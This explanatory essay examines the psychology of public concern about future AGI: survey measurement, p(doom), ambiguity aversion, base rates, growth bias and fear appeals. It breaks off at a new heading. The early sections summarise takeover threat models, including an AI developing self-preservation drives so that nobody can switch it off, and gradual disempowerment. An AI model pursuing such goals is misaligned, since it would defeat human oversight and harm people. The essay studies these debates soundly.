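# The psychology of public concern about future artificial general intelligence

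## What concern about future AGI means and how it is measured

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence able to do almost any intellectual task that a person can. Some researchers think that building it, or the more powerful systems that may follow, could kill everyone or leave people permanently without control over their own future. Others think the danger is remote or imaginary. Some members of the public hold each of these views, and many others worry about the prospect when a pollster raises it but rank it well below other problems when they have to choose. Psychologists, political scientists and polling firms study these reactions, but their results are easy to misread, partly because "concern" and "AGI" are both loose terms.

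### AGI, superintelligence, existential risk and p(doom)

There is no agreed definition of AGI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described it as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) collects several definitions, including this one, and rejects them. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems from 0% to 100% on the kinds of cognitive test that psychologists give to people. Field (2025) used a higher threshold in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts, defining AGI as a system that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

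The definition of AGI became more than an academic question in September 2026. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), AI met some older definitions several years ago, but today's systems still lack faculties that other definitions treat as essential. So two people who answer the same question about AGI may have quite different machines in mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that even among AI researchers, the median forecast differed by more than 69 years depending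 on whether the question concerned "full automation of labor" or machines able to do most human professions as well as a typical person.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among those fields. How many things an AI can do is separate from how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do little else, while the first large language models could attempt many tasks but were barely articulate. People don't usually make this distinction in conversation, and many who say "AGI" mean superintelligence.

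*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction is the clearest case, but the definition also includes a world in which people survive and permanently lose any say over their future. A survey question about extinction alone therefore covers less than one about "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

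P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's own estimate of the chance that AI causes such a catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that people mean different things by "doom" and have no standard method for arriving at the number. Estimates also come with different conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) gives two examples. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% with no time limit, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These figures are not directly comparable, because someone who gave Williams's answer but thought a slowdown likely could have a lower overall estimate than Irving's.

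### Why some researchers expect danger and others doubt it

Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, gives a version of the argument that AGI would be dangerous. A machine that matched the best human minds would already exceed them in speed. It could probably read and rewrite its own code and copy itself, so it might improve very fast. Nobody has a reliable method for keeping its goals in line with human ones, and people would be badly placed in a conflict with something much more capable than they are. The machine would not need to be malicious. In Bostrom's example, someone tells a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) also cites a slower route, which Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas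 and colleagues call gradual disempowerment, in which the systems that make up a society each drift out of human control with no single moment of takeover.

Field took the most common objections from 42 interviews with AI researchers and put them to the 111 experts. Among the experts, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 35% agreed that people can always just turn a misbehaving AI off. Experts who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to believe that people could switch it off and that the risks were overstated, while those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected drives for self-preservation to emerge. The central question is whether advanced AI will pursue goals, because a system that does has a reason to keep anyone from switching it off.

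Even here the word "concern" gives trouble. In Field's sample 43% thought catastrophic risks overstated, yet 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them. Unless many people skipped a question, about a fifth of the experts or more must have agreed with both. (Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, so the percentages describe the respondents better than they describe the profession.)

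### Five things that "concern" covers

Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) stress in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* that what people think about AI, how they feel about it and what they do about it are separate. Researchers have mostly studied what people think. Across the 189 public opinion surveys in the database the paper used, 88% of questions measured beliefs and evaluations, 4% feelings and 7% behaviour.

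It helps to divide concern about AGI more finely, into five parts. Perceived likelihood is how probable someone thinks the bad outcome is. Worry is how much the thought of it troubles them. Salience is how readily the issue comes to mind unprompted, and priority is how it ranks against other issues competing for attention or money. Willingness to act is how ready they are to sign petitions, donate, protest or vote because of the issue. The table applies these distinctions to Ruth, an invented 52-year-old school-bus dispatcher who is halfway through an online survey.

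| What the question measures | The question | Ruth's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived likelihood | How likely is it that AI will one day cause human extinction? | Somewhat likely |
| Worry | How worried are you about that? | Very worried |
| Salience | What is the most important problem facing the country? (blank box) | Housing costs |
| Priority | Rank these ten issues for the government to deal with. | AI comes eighth |
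| Willingness to act | Would you sign a petition? Would you change your vote? | Yes; no |

Ruth's answers are sincere and don't contradict each other. The worry question mentions AI, and she reports a real feeling about it. The blank box doesn't mention AI, and her rent went up in March, so she thinks of that instead. When she ranks the ten issues, she compares AI with problems that are already costing her money. A newspaper could call her alarmed or indifferent, depending on whether it printed only her second answer or only her fourth. Conversely, a calm person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% may still rank AI first because everyone's life is at stake.

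Experts' answers about severity and concern also differ. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks. The risk of overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked 20th by severity but eighth when the experts each picked the three risks that concerned them most. The two rankings are not fully comparable, because only specialists in a given risk rated its severity, while all the experts picked top concerns.

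It is even harder to infer from an opinion how someone will act. Dreksler and colleagues warn that people who support a use of AI may not intend to use it themselves, and that people who oppose it may never let that affect their vote. Signing a petition is at least an action, and the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which opposes a rush to build such systems, has more than 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. But signing takes only a minute, and nobody knows where the signers would rank the issue against their other worries.

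### Judging something that has never happened

An insurer can estimate the chance that a house will burn down by counting fires among similar houses. The risk from AGI can't be estimated this way, because no machine has wiped out or disempowered a species, and it isn't clear which past events are similar enough to use instead. Counting new technologies that frightened people and turned out fine would give a different estimate from counting species that lost out to a cleverer competitor. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and Mandel regards AGI as an extreme case of it, in which both sides rely on loose analogies.

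Experts disagree too widely for their opinion to fill the gap. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that among 1,321 AI researchers who answered one question about extinction or permanent disempowerment, the middle 90% of estimates ran from 0% to 70%.

Bostrom argued that a risk can be real relative to what people know, even when there are no past cases from which to calculate a probability. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but given what people understood then, the risk was real and they had to base their decisions on it. Bostrom also suspected that human fear is a poor guide in such cases, because people learned to handle predators, poisonous food, car accidents and epidemics by trial and error, and nobody can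 learn that way from extinction. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the resulting "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting early may mean bad policy and waiting for firm evidence may leave society exposed.

Researchers can measure the error in people's estimates of familiar hazards by comparing them with death statistics, but no comparable data exist for future AGI. They can still detect when people contradict themselves or change their estimates because of an irrelevant detail, but they can't measure how far those estimates are from the truth.

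### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theories offer mechanisms that might explain concern about AGI, but psychologists developed most of them for other threats, and a theory that seems to fit AGI may never have been tested on it. Trait surveys, which combine a personality questionnaire with questions about AI, show which kinds of people worry more, but not whether the trait caused the worry. In judgement studies, people estimate probabilities or weigh outcomes against each other. Their answers can reveal how they reason, but not whether their estimates are correct. Experiments can establish that a message changed people's answers, but researchers usually measure the change a few minutes after people read the message, so it may not last a month.

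News and search records have the advantage of not depending on survey answers. Researchers can use them to date a surge of attention to the day, but someone who searches for "AI extinction" may be frightened, curious or doing homework. National polls with good samples and fair wording can estimate how common an opinion is in a country, but they rarely show why people hold it. Samples are often poor. Of 112 studies for which Dreksler and colleagues had data, 18% used probability sampling, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. Results can also depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median estimate of around 50% from the audience at a Harvard event, whereas AI researchers gave a median of 5% on nearly the same question.

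A correlation, written r, measures how closely two things go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1, the two rise in perfect step; at −1, one falls in perfect step as the other rises; and at 0, they have no straight-line relationship. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one that goes with variation in the other. Field drew links between experts' beliefs only where r was at least 0.25, so a link can mean that only about 6% of the variation in one belief goes with variation in the other.

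A correlation also doesn't establish a cause. Field found that the experts who knew least about AI safety ideas were the least concerned. Reading about these ideas may make people worry, worried people may be more likely to read about them, or a job in AI safety may bring both the knowledge and the worry. A cross-sectional survey, which is taken only once, cannot distinguish between these explanations.

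Field also had a computer randomly assign each expert one of four readings: three warnings about technology and a magazine article on AI that left out AGI and extinction. Random assignment should make the groups similar on average in everything else, including their earlier opinions, so any later difference too large to be luck comes from the reading. Luck is a real possibility here, since the 111 experts were split into groups of about 28.

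An effect size measures how big a difference is. One common version, d, is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical answer lies from the average. Asked on a five-point scale how much they agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, the academics in Field's study averaged 2.93 and the safety researchers 1.29. The standard deviation was 1.32, so d is 1.64 divided by 1.32, or about 1.2. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so this is a very large gap, although it rests on about ten safety researchers at most. On whether safety work wastes time, the same two groups differed by about 0.1, which is negligible. The effect size is worth checking whenever a finding is called "statistically significant", because that phrase means only that chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. In a survey of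 ten thousand people, even a trivial gap can be statistically significant.

### Explaining a belief does not refute it

Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024) propose in *Are the robots taking over?* that a lack of education about AI is one of the greatest drivers of fear that it will end humanity. Field's results could support the opposite explanation, that experts dismiss the danger because they haven't learned the arguments for it. Both explanations could be right about the people they describe, but neither is evidence about whether AGI is dangerous.

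If a psychologist shows that a person fears AGI because they find uncertainty unbearable, or dismisses the danger because nothing like it has happened before, that is a reason to give the person's opinion less weight as evidence. Judging whether AGI is dangerous still requires assessing the arguments about goals, control and off switches. Agreement between groups doesn't settle the question either. Mandel found that the public and experts roughly agreed that AI is the greatest existential risk, and noted that both groups might be overestimating it.

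## How uncertainty and past experience shape judgements of a new threat

AGI has no track record, so people's judgements of it depend on how they handle uncertainty and on their other experiences. Psychologists and economists have studied both for decades, mostly through studies of anxious patients and students and experiments with bags of coloured chips.

### Intolerance of uncertainty and need for closure

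People with a high intolerance of uncertainty find unclear or unpredictable situations distressing, even when nothing bad is likely to happen. They may find waiting for a medical result harder than getting a mildly bad one. Psychologists measure this trait by asking people to rate how well each of 27 statements, or 12 in a shorter version, describes them. The original researchers wanted to understand generalised anxiety disorder, but later studies also found high scores among people with depression, eating disorders and several other conditions.

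People who score high on intolerance of uncertainty see more threat in ordinary unclear situations and feel less safe in them. In some laboratory experiments, people learn that a signal comes before something unpleasant, and then the unpleasant thing stops coming. High scorers keep sweating at the signal after it has become harmless. A warning about AGI has no such clear end point, since there may never be a day when everybody learns that the danger has passed.

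High scorers may not all say they are afraid of AGI. Some people try to escape the feeling by checking and gathering information, while others avoid the situation or push the thought away. One person might read about AI safety every evening and another might change the subject whenever it comes up, and both could be acting on the same discomfort. The second person may look unconcerned in a survey that compares trait scores with stated fear of AI.

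Need for closure is a related idea, but it concerns the wish for a definite answer more than the distress of lacking one. Arie Kruglanski and Donna Webster, who set out the theory in *Motivated closing of the mind* (1996), say it makes people "seize" on an answer as soon as they can and then "freeze" on it, keeping it for as long as possible. Some people feel this need more strongly than others, and circumstances such as a deadline can raise it in anyone.

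People with a strong need for closure tend to respond to an unclear question by adopting the first hypothesis somebody suggests and ignoring information against it, according to *Search for Expectancy-Inconsistent Information Reduces Uncertainty Better*. The theory therefore predicts that they will hold firm opinions about AGI, but not which opinions. Suppose two brothers both have a strong need for closure and dislike estimates such as "perhaps 10%, but it could easily be 1% or 40%". One first hears about AGI from a documentary on extinction, and the other from an engineer friend who thinks the subject is silly. Years later, each may still hold the view he heard first.

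Research on risky behaviour is similarly mixed. According to *The relationship between college students' legal cognition and maladaptive risk-taking behaviors*, need for closure makes people cautious when it mainly leads them to avoid uncertainty, but the urge to settle a question quickly can also lead to hasty, risky decisions.

### Ambiguity aversion and Ellsberg's urns

Economists study a narrower reaction, ambiguity aversion, which is a preference for known odds over unknown ones. Daniel Ellsberg gave the classic demonstration in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. A second urn also holds 100 red and black balls, but in an unknown mix. Most people choose to draw from the first urn when a red ball wins $100, and most choose it again when the prize switches to black.

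No set of probabilities can explain both choices. Someone who prefers the first urn when betting on red seems to think the chance of red in the second urn is below 50%. If they also prefer the first urn when betting on black, they seem to think the chance of black in the second is below 50% too. But every ball is red or black, so the two chances have to add to 100%. Ellsberg tried his puzzles on some of the leading economists and decision theorists of the time. Several, including Leonard Savage, kept their choices after careful thought, even though these choices violated Savage's own theory of rational choice.

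Ellsberg proposed that people have a best guess about the odds but, because they don't fully trust it, also give some weight to the worst case:

value of a bet = c × (value on the best guess) + (1 − c) × (value in the worst case)

Here c is the person's confidence in the guess, from 0 to 1. Someone who guesses that the second urn is half red, with a confidence of 0.8, values the bet at 0.8 × $50 + 0.2 × $0, or $40. The first urn is worth $50 to them, so they choose it. A minority of people preferred the second urn both times, and Ellsberg thought them just as reasonable. To account for them, he later replaced the worst case with a mixture of the worst and best cases. If an optimistic person gives the best case 60% of the remaining 0.2 weight, the second urn is worth 0.8 × $50 + 0.2 × $60, or $52, and they prefer it.

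By the same arithmetic, two people with identical information could react differently to AGI. Suppose both think the chance of catastrophe is about 5%, with a confidence of 0.8, and both know that expert estimates run from 0% to 70%, the range Kauk reported for the middle 90% of AI researchers. The one who focuses on the worst estimate will act as if the chance were 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 70%, or 18%, while the one who focuses on the best will act as if it were 4%. These numbers are only an illustration, and nobody has fitted Ellsberg's formula to opinions about AGI.

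It is also unclear how common ambiguity aversion is. In *Ambiguity aversion is the exception*, Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015) gave more than 500 participants choices between bags with known and unknown mixes of coloured chips. Each participant faced only one type of gamble, such as a 50% chance of winning €20 or a 10% chance of losing it. Participants picked their own winning colour so that they would not suspect the experimenters of rigging the bag. They disliked the unknown bag when they had an even chance of winning, but were mostly indifferent to ambiguity, or even preferred it, when the gamble involved losses or smaller chances.

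Of these gambles, the one with an unlikely loss is most like an AI catastrophe. Earlier studies had found that people dislike ambiguity about unlikely losses, and the participants who had a preference did too. But the stakes were €20 rather than everyone's life, so the experiment can't show how people would feel about unknown odds of extinction.

### Reading "nobody knows" as "probably fine"

Some people hear "nobody knows how AGI will turn out" as a warning, and others find it reassuring. The economist Tyler Cowen took the second view in his sceptical piece *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He pointed out that nobody at the start of printing or of fossil fuels had much idea what they would bring. He concluded that the right response to predictions of existential risk from AGI was "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is pretty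 unlikely.

Cowen also gave a psychological explanation of alarm. Destroying things is easier than creating them, and it is easier to describe than how a complicated society would adapt to AI and hold together. So, in his view, the longer people argue about the distant future, the gloomier they become and the more they believe they can predict it.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that it is a fallacy to reason from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it'll be fine". His counterexample is an alien starship 100 miles long approaching Earth. People would have no idea what the aliens wanted, but that would be a poor reason to relax.

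Alexander then tried to find a better version of the argument. In one version, death is only one of a hundred things the starship could bring, so its chance is about 1%. But adding more harmless possibilities to the list, such as an empty ship or aliens who want to buy uranium, would not make people any safer. In another version, people need proof before they take a danger seriously. Alexander compared this with doctors who told the public that there was no evidence of the new coronavirus spreading between people, when nobody had yet done a study.

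This seems right to me as far as it goes, but there is a problem with Alexander's own rule that someone with no information about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. The answer depends on the wording of the question. If the possible outcomes are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", each gets 50%, but if they are "catastrophe", "paradise" and "little change", catastrophe gets 33%. Complete ignorance therefore doesn't produce any particular number. Still, a low estimate needs reasons as much as a high one does, and radical uncertainty should make confident optimists less confident too.

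Cowen's post is stronger as an argument about what to do. Cowen called existential risk a distant possibility and had funded some research on alignment, the attempt to give AI systems goals that match human ones. But he thought the long calm most Americans had lived through was ending anyway, so halting AI would bring its own unknowns. Alexander concentrated on the probability of extinction and didn't answer this. Even if no option is safe, though, some may be much more dangerous than others, and choosing between them requires the sort of estimate that Cowen declined to give.

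Some people who wait for proof of a threat consider themselves cautious. In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI could kill everyone, used the example of a toll bridge to show that caution can mean opposite things. Someone forecasting the bridge's revenue is cautious if they assume half the expected traffic, while the engineer designing it is cautious if they assume ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks. A scientist who declines to predict a catastrophe without proof is cautious like the forecaster, but someone deciding whether to build AGI is in a position closer to the engineer's.

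### What a quiet record can show

People also judge new dangers by what has happened to them so far. *Rock is Strong* takes up Scott Alexander's example of a security guard in a building that is rarely robbed. Every time the guard checks a noise, it is the wind, so the guard eventually concludes that it is always the wind. This belief is correct almost every night, but it fails when there is a robbery.

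In choice experiments, people who learn the odds by trying the options repeatedly tend to choose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they are, partly because many of them never encounter the rare outcome. When people read the odds instead, they tend to give small probabilities too much weight, as participants did when Kocher and colleagues offered them gambles with stated odds. This may matter for AGI because the public learns about the danger in both ways. Someone who has had hundreds of harmless experiences with a helpful chatbot might underrate the danger, while someone who reads "5% chance of extinction" might overrate it.

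Even a careful observer can learn little from a short record. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, an observer has about a 74% chance (0.99^30) of watching for 30 years without seeing it. It would take 69 years of watching to have an even chance of seeing it.

A person who has seen no disasters in 30 years might put the chance at zero, because zero divided by 30 is zero. The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed another method, the rule of succession. If something has happened s times in n trials, the chance that it happens on the next trial is (s + 1) / (n + 2). With no disasters in 30 years, this gives 1/32, or about 3%, for the next year. That is three times the true figure in this example, but more sensible than zero.

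The rule assumes that, before seeing any evidence, the observer thinks every yearly chance from 0% to 100% is equally plausible. This is a strange starting point for most disasters, because it gives a 50% chance in the first year. The rule also assumes that the yearly chance stays the same and that each year is independent of the others.

Laplace's rule assumes that the chance of an event stays the same from year to year, which may not be true of a new technology. AI systems change every year, and the danger could rise as they become more capable or fall as engineers learn to control them. Thirty years with programs too weak to take over anything provide very little evidence about the first year with a program that could. Similarly, a teenager's years without a crash before she starts driving are a poor guide to her risk once she does. With extinction, people would also see none in the past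 record whatever the odds had been, because nobody would survive to see one.

Experience is still a useful guide in general. A guard who assumes a noise is the wind will usually be right, and the police would soon stop responding to a guard who called them every night. Similarly, a sceptic who distrusts every new prediction of disaster will be right far more often than someone who believes them all. The sceptic's rule works worst when a danger is both rare and too large to recover from, and the two sides disagree about whether AGI is such a danger.

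### Earlier technologies and failed predictions of doom

Since there is no record for AGI itself, sceptics often turn to the record of other technologies. This runs into the reference class problem, and Alexander put numbers on it. There have been about a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none of them killed humanity, which suggests a chance of about 0% for the next one. But on about a dozen occasions a more intelligent species has succeeded an earlier human-like one, and each time the successor wiped out its predecessor, which suggests about 100%. (This second count is shakier than it sounds, because nobody knows exactly how most of those earlier species disappeared.)

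Which count fits AGI better depends on whether advanced AI will pursue goals of its own, the question that divided Field's experts. An AI that only does what people tell it resembles a printing press. One that competes with people for resources is more like a rival species, though an unusual one because people built it.

Failed predictions give sceptics a second argument. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and nothing on that scale happened. People who remember this have good reason to be wary of the next confident forecast. Some people now make the same complaint about AI, pointing out that safety advocates worried about successive generations of models, each of which turned out less dangerous than they had feared.

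When a predicted catastrophe does not happen, this should count more against a forecaster who gave it a higher probability. Suppose one campaigner says that each new generation of AI has a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe, and another says 10%. Five generations then pass safely. If the first campaigner were right, the chance of this would be 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If the second were right, it would be 0.9⁵, or 59%. Five safe generations therefore practically refute the first estimate but only modestly weaken the second. Someone who initially thought the second campaigner and a sceptic who put the chance at zero were equally likely to be right should still give the campaigner a 37% chance of being right (0.59 divided by 1.59).

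People rarely do this calculation, and a string of harmless releases may discredit all the warnings alike. This is partly fair when campaigners refuse to give numbers, because a forecaster who says only that disaster "could" follow each release can never be wrong and so has no track record.

### Exponential growth bias

Experience can also mislead people about how fast something will grow. Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by repeated multiplication. People often extend a trend as if it added the same amount each year, because many familiar things, such as a child's height or money saved monthly in a jar, grow roughly that way over short periods.

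Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every six months. After a year it is 4, a gain of 3. Someone who extends the first year's growth in a straight line will expect a gain of 3 in every later year.

| Years passed | Doubling every six months | Straight line from the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 7 |
| 3 | 64 | 10 |
| 4 | 256 | 13 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 16 |

After five years the quantity is 1,024 times its starting size, while the straight line gives 16 times. The observer was right about the first year, but the line gives about half the true figure after two years and 1/64 of it after five.

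Exponential growth bias explains why someone might underestimate growth that really is exponential, but it isn't evidence that AI's dangerous abilities are growing exponentially or will continue to. Many things that double for a while slow down later, as an epidemic does when it runs out of people to infect. Someone who has learned to distrust linear projections can make the opposite mistake and keep projecting a doubling long after it has stopped. Growth in a measurable quantity such as computing power also doesn't translate directly into a probability of catastrophe.

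### Psychological distance and the self-reference effect

Psychological distance is how remote something feels in time, place, likelihood or relevance to oneself. People tend to think about distant things in abstract terms and nearby things in concrete ones, which may help explain why someone can discuss human extinction calmly but lose sleep over a sick pet. AGI can seem distant in several of these ways, although less so to someone who already works alongside AI. This distance can change. In two experiments described in *The As-If Machine* (2026), personalised AI simulations made long-term policy risks feel closer, though neither risk was AGI.

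People remember information better when they have related it to themselves, which is known as the self-reference effect. In the classic experiments, people judge whether some words describe them and whether others have a given meaning, and later they recall more of the first group. A school-bus dispatcher, for example, would probably remember an article about AI taking over bus schedules better than one about AI taking over the planet.

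Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, combined several of these ideas to explain why warnings of extinction have not produced a mass movement. They argued that people underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI quickly improves itself feels unrealistic and is easy to dismiss. They also argued that because people have no experience of anything like an AI takeover, accepting the danger "feels like a leap of faith". Their third explanation was that people avoid reminders of death. They concluded that campaigners should talk about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and dangers to children, and ran a message test to support this.

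The argument is plausible but calls for some caution. The four researchers work for campaigning and policy organisations, and their stated purpose was to mobilise the public to demand rules for AI. That doesn't make them wrong, and campaigners have good reason to learn why a message fails. But the researchers assume the case for extinction risk is sound, so when it doesn't move people, they look for a fault in how people think. If the risk were very small, a lack of alarm would need no special explanation.

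The psychology that Trippenbach and colleagues cite comes from research on other subjects. Remembering a word better because it describes oneself is quite different from taking a threat seriously because it affects one's own life. Growth bias might make a fast scenario feel implausible, but plenty of people could reject it because they have heard the argument and think it is mistaken. Trippenbach and colleagues reported that around 60% of people in various polls said they were concerned about losing control of AI. So the barriers the researchers describe can't be stopping most people from taking in the idea. They would have to work later, between people saying they are worried and doing something about it.

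### Films and the availability heuristic

People can still imagine a threat that has no real examples. In 1973, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, which is judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one of their tests, most people thought that K was more common as the first letter of English words than as the third. The reverse is true, but it is much easier to think of words by their first letter. The heuristic usually works well enough because common things are generally easier to remember, but it fails when something else makes an example memorable.

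For AGI, the most memorable examples are fictional. *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* have given millions of people a picture of machines turning on humanity, and availability could make that outcome seem likelier than it is. Sceptics use this to dismiss alarm. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of debates about AI risk, found two speakers who argued that the public's fear of AI comes from fiction and culture rather than rational assessment, and six who argued that complacency and denial were delaying work on safety. Both groups gave psychological explanations for the other side's opinion, and the number of speakers doesn't show which is correct.

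Trippenbach and colleagues thought films could also have the opposite effect. Science fiction helps people picture a loss of control, but its many killer robots and heroic rescues may make the danger seem like part of a superhero story and not something a government should discuss. The same film could make an AI takeover both easy to imagine and embarrassing to mention. This could explain why someone would tell an anonymous pollster that extinction is possible but never raise it with friends, though this is speculative.

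They also recommended using availability deliberately. Their example was the public reaction to a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot, and they acknowledged that such a story can lead people to think these deaths are more common than they may be. This supports the sceptic's complaint that vivid cases can make people more afraid than the facts justify. Campaigners who know this have a reason to choose such cases.

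Trippenbach and colleagues considered one awkward case for their view, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war. They credited it with changing public opinion and policy, although no full nuclear war had ever taken place. They argued that viewers could still connect the film to real events, because two cities had suffered nuclear attack and millions of people remembered the bombing of the Second World War. This may be right, but they supplied the explanation after the fact, and we can't use one successful film to separate the effect of those memories from the effect of a frightening story. By 1983 people had also lived for decades with real missiles and two governments that threatened to use them.

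## How powerlessness, fear of death and social pressure shape reactions

Many people who say they worry about AI do little about it. A simple explanation is that they can't see anything useful to do. Psychologists have studied this feeling of powerlessness since the 1960s, and their theories differ on whether it makes people avoid a danger, deny it or trust the authorities to handle it. Other explanations involve the fear of death or the wish not to look foolish.

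### Locus of control, efficacy and learned helplessness

In 1966 the American psychologist Julian Rotter published a questionnaire on locus of control, meaning whether a person believes that outcomes depend on their own actions (internal) or on fate and other people (external). Respondents read 29 pairs of statements and choose the one in each pair that they agree with more. One pair contrasts the view that an average citizen can influence the government with the view that a few powerful people run the world.

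Hanna Levenson later divided external locus of control into belief in chance and belief in powerful other people. This distinction is useful for AGI. Someone who thinks a few chief executives will decide what happens with AI may feel as powerless as someone who thinks fate will, but has people to hold responsible and might support a law to restrain them.

Locus of control is a general outlook, whereas perceived efficacy is the belief that an effective response to a particular danger exists and that oneself, or a group one belongs to, can carry it out. A plumber who built up her own business may be sure that hard work leads to success and still have no idea how anyone could make AGI safe. She might also believe that she can carry out a response, such as signing a petition, but doubt that it would change anything.

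Learned helplessness is the passivity that can follow when people or animals repeatedly find that nothing they do makes a difference. In a 1967 experiment by Martin Seligman and Steven Maier, some dogs could stop electric shocks by pressing a panel, while others received the same shocks but couldn't stop them. Later the researchers put both groups in a box where a dog could escape the shocks by jumping a barrier. Most of the dogs that had been able to stop the shocks soon learned to jump, but most of the others didn't. In 2016 Maier and Seligman revised their explanation, arguing that passivity is the default reaction to prolonged bad events and that what animals learn is that they have control.

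The comparison with AGI is loose, because nobody has repeatedly tried and failed to stop an AGI. People may still bring a sense of futility from elsewhere, such as years of voting and signing petitions with no visible result. If Maier and Seligman's newer view also applies to people, campaigners would need to give them some experience of influence, because telling them not to despair would not be enough.

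### The extended parallel process model

Kim Witte, a communication researcher, set out the extended parallel process model in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). A fear appeal is a message meant to change people's behaviour by frightening them. Witte applied the model to environmental and technological risks in *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995).

According to Witte's model, someone who hears a warning first judges how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they do nothing. If it seems serious, they become afraid and judge whether the recommended action works and whether they can do it. If they think they can avert the danger, they try to, which Witte calls danger control. If they think they can't, they try to get rid of the fear instead, which is called fear control. They may avoid the subject, deny the danger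 or decide that the person warning them is trying to manipulate them.

People therefore react more strongly to larger threats, and their sense of efficacy determines the direction of that reaction. The table applies the model to a warning that AGI could kill everyone.

| | Believes people can do something effective | Believes nobody like them can do anything |
|---|---|---|
| **Sees a serious threat** | Danger control: reads about the proposals, writes to a representative, supports a law | Fear control: changes the subject, decides it is all hype, resents the people giving the warning |
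| **Sees little threat** | No reaction: agrees that rules would be easy to pass but sees no need for them | No reaction: forgets the warning by dinner |

Many warnings about extinction don't mention anything an ordinary person could do. Witte argued that people then fall back on their past experience and existing beliefs. Someone who already thinks technology companies ignore the public will probably feel powerless.

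The model also implies that a stronger warning can backfire. Suppose Ruth, the invented bus dispatcher, rates the public's ability to influence AI at 5 out of 10. As her sense of the threat rises from 2 to 4, she becomes more willing to act. At 6, the threat exceeds her sense of efficacy, so she gives up and starts managing her fear instead. Witte calls this threshold the critical point. On this account, a campaigner who makes the danger more vivid without offering a better response could lose people who were about to help.

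After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, European authorities tried to reassure people that their own reactors were safe. But in a poll Witte cites, taken near two French nuclear power stations, more people wanted to know what measures would protect them in an accident (40%) than wanted information on the risk of one (11%). Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into homes, presented the opposite problem. Tests were cheap and simple, but most people ignored the official advice to test because they didn't think the gas was dangerous.

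The model predicts that people who feel powerless about AGI may stay worried but pay less attention to it and do less about it. People who avoid the subject still believe in the danger, so they may truthfully tell a pollster they are "very worried" and then go back to not thinking about it. But the model also allows for denial, and people who deny the danger will say they aren't worried. Since the model is consistent with both high and low worry among powerless people, a survey that finds either is only weak support for it. A better test would be to offer worried people a response to the danger that they find believable and see whether they become more interested and more active.

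The model also fits political action awkwardly. Witte's examples include sunscreen and condoms, which one person can use to protect themselves. A person acting alone cannot protect themselves from AGI, so an effective response would have to come from governments, companies or large groups of citizens. Witte counted angry protest by people living next to a reactor as fear control. A protest against an AI company might equally be danger control, if the protesters think it could lead to regulation.

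People might also do nothing because one letter is very unlikely to change what a government does about AI, and they may reasonably prefer to spend the time on something else. This would produce the same pattern of high worry and little action without anyone suppressing their fear. But we would expect people who are managing fear to avoid even an easy, interesting article about AI risk, which people who merely think they have no influence have no reason to do.

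### Evidence from health campaigns

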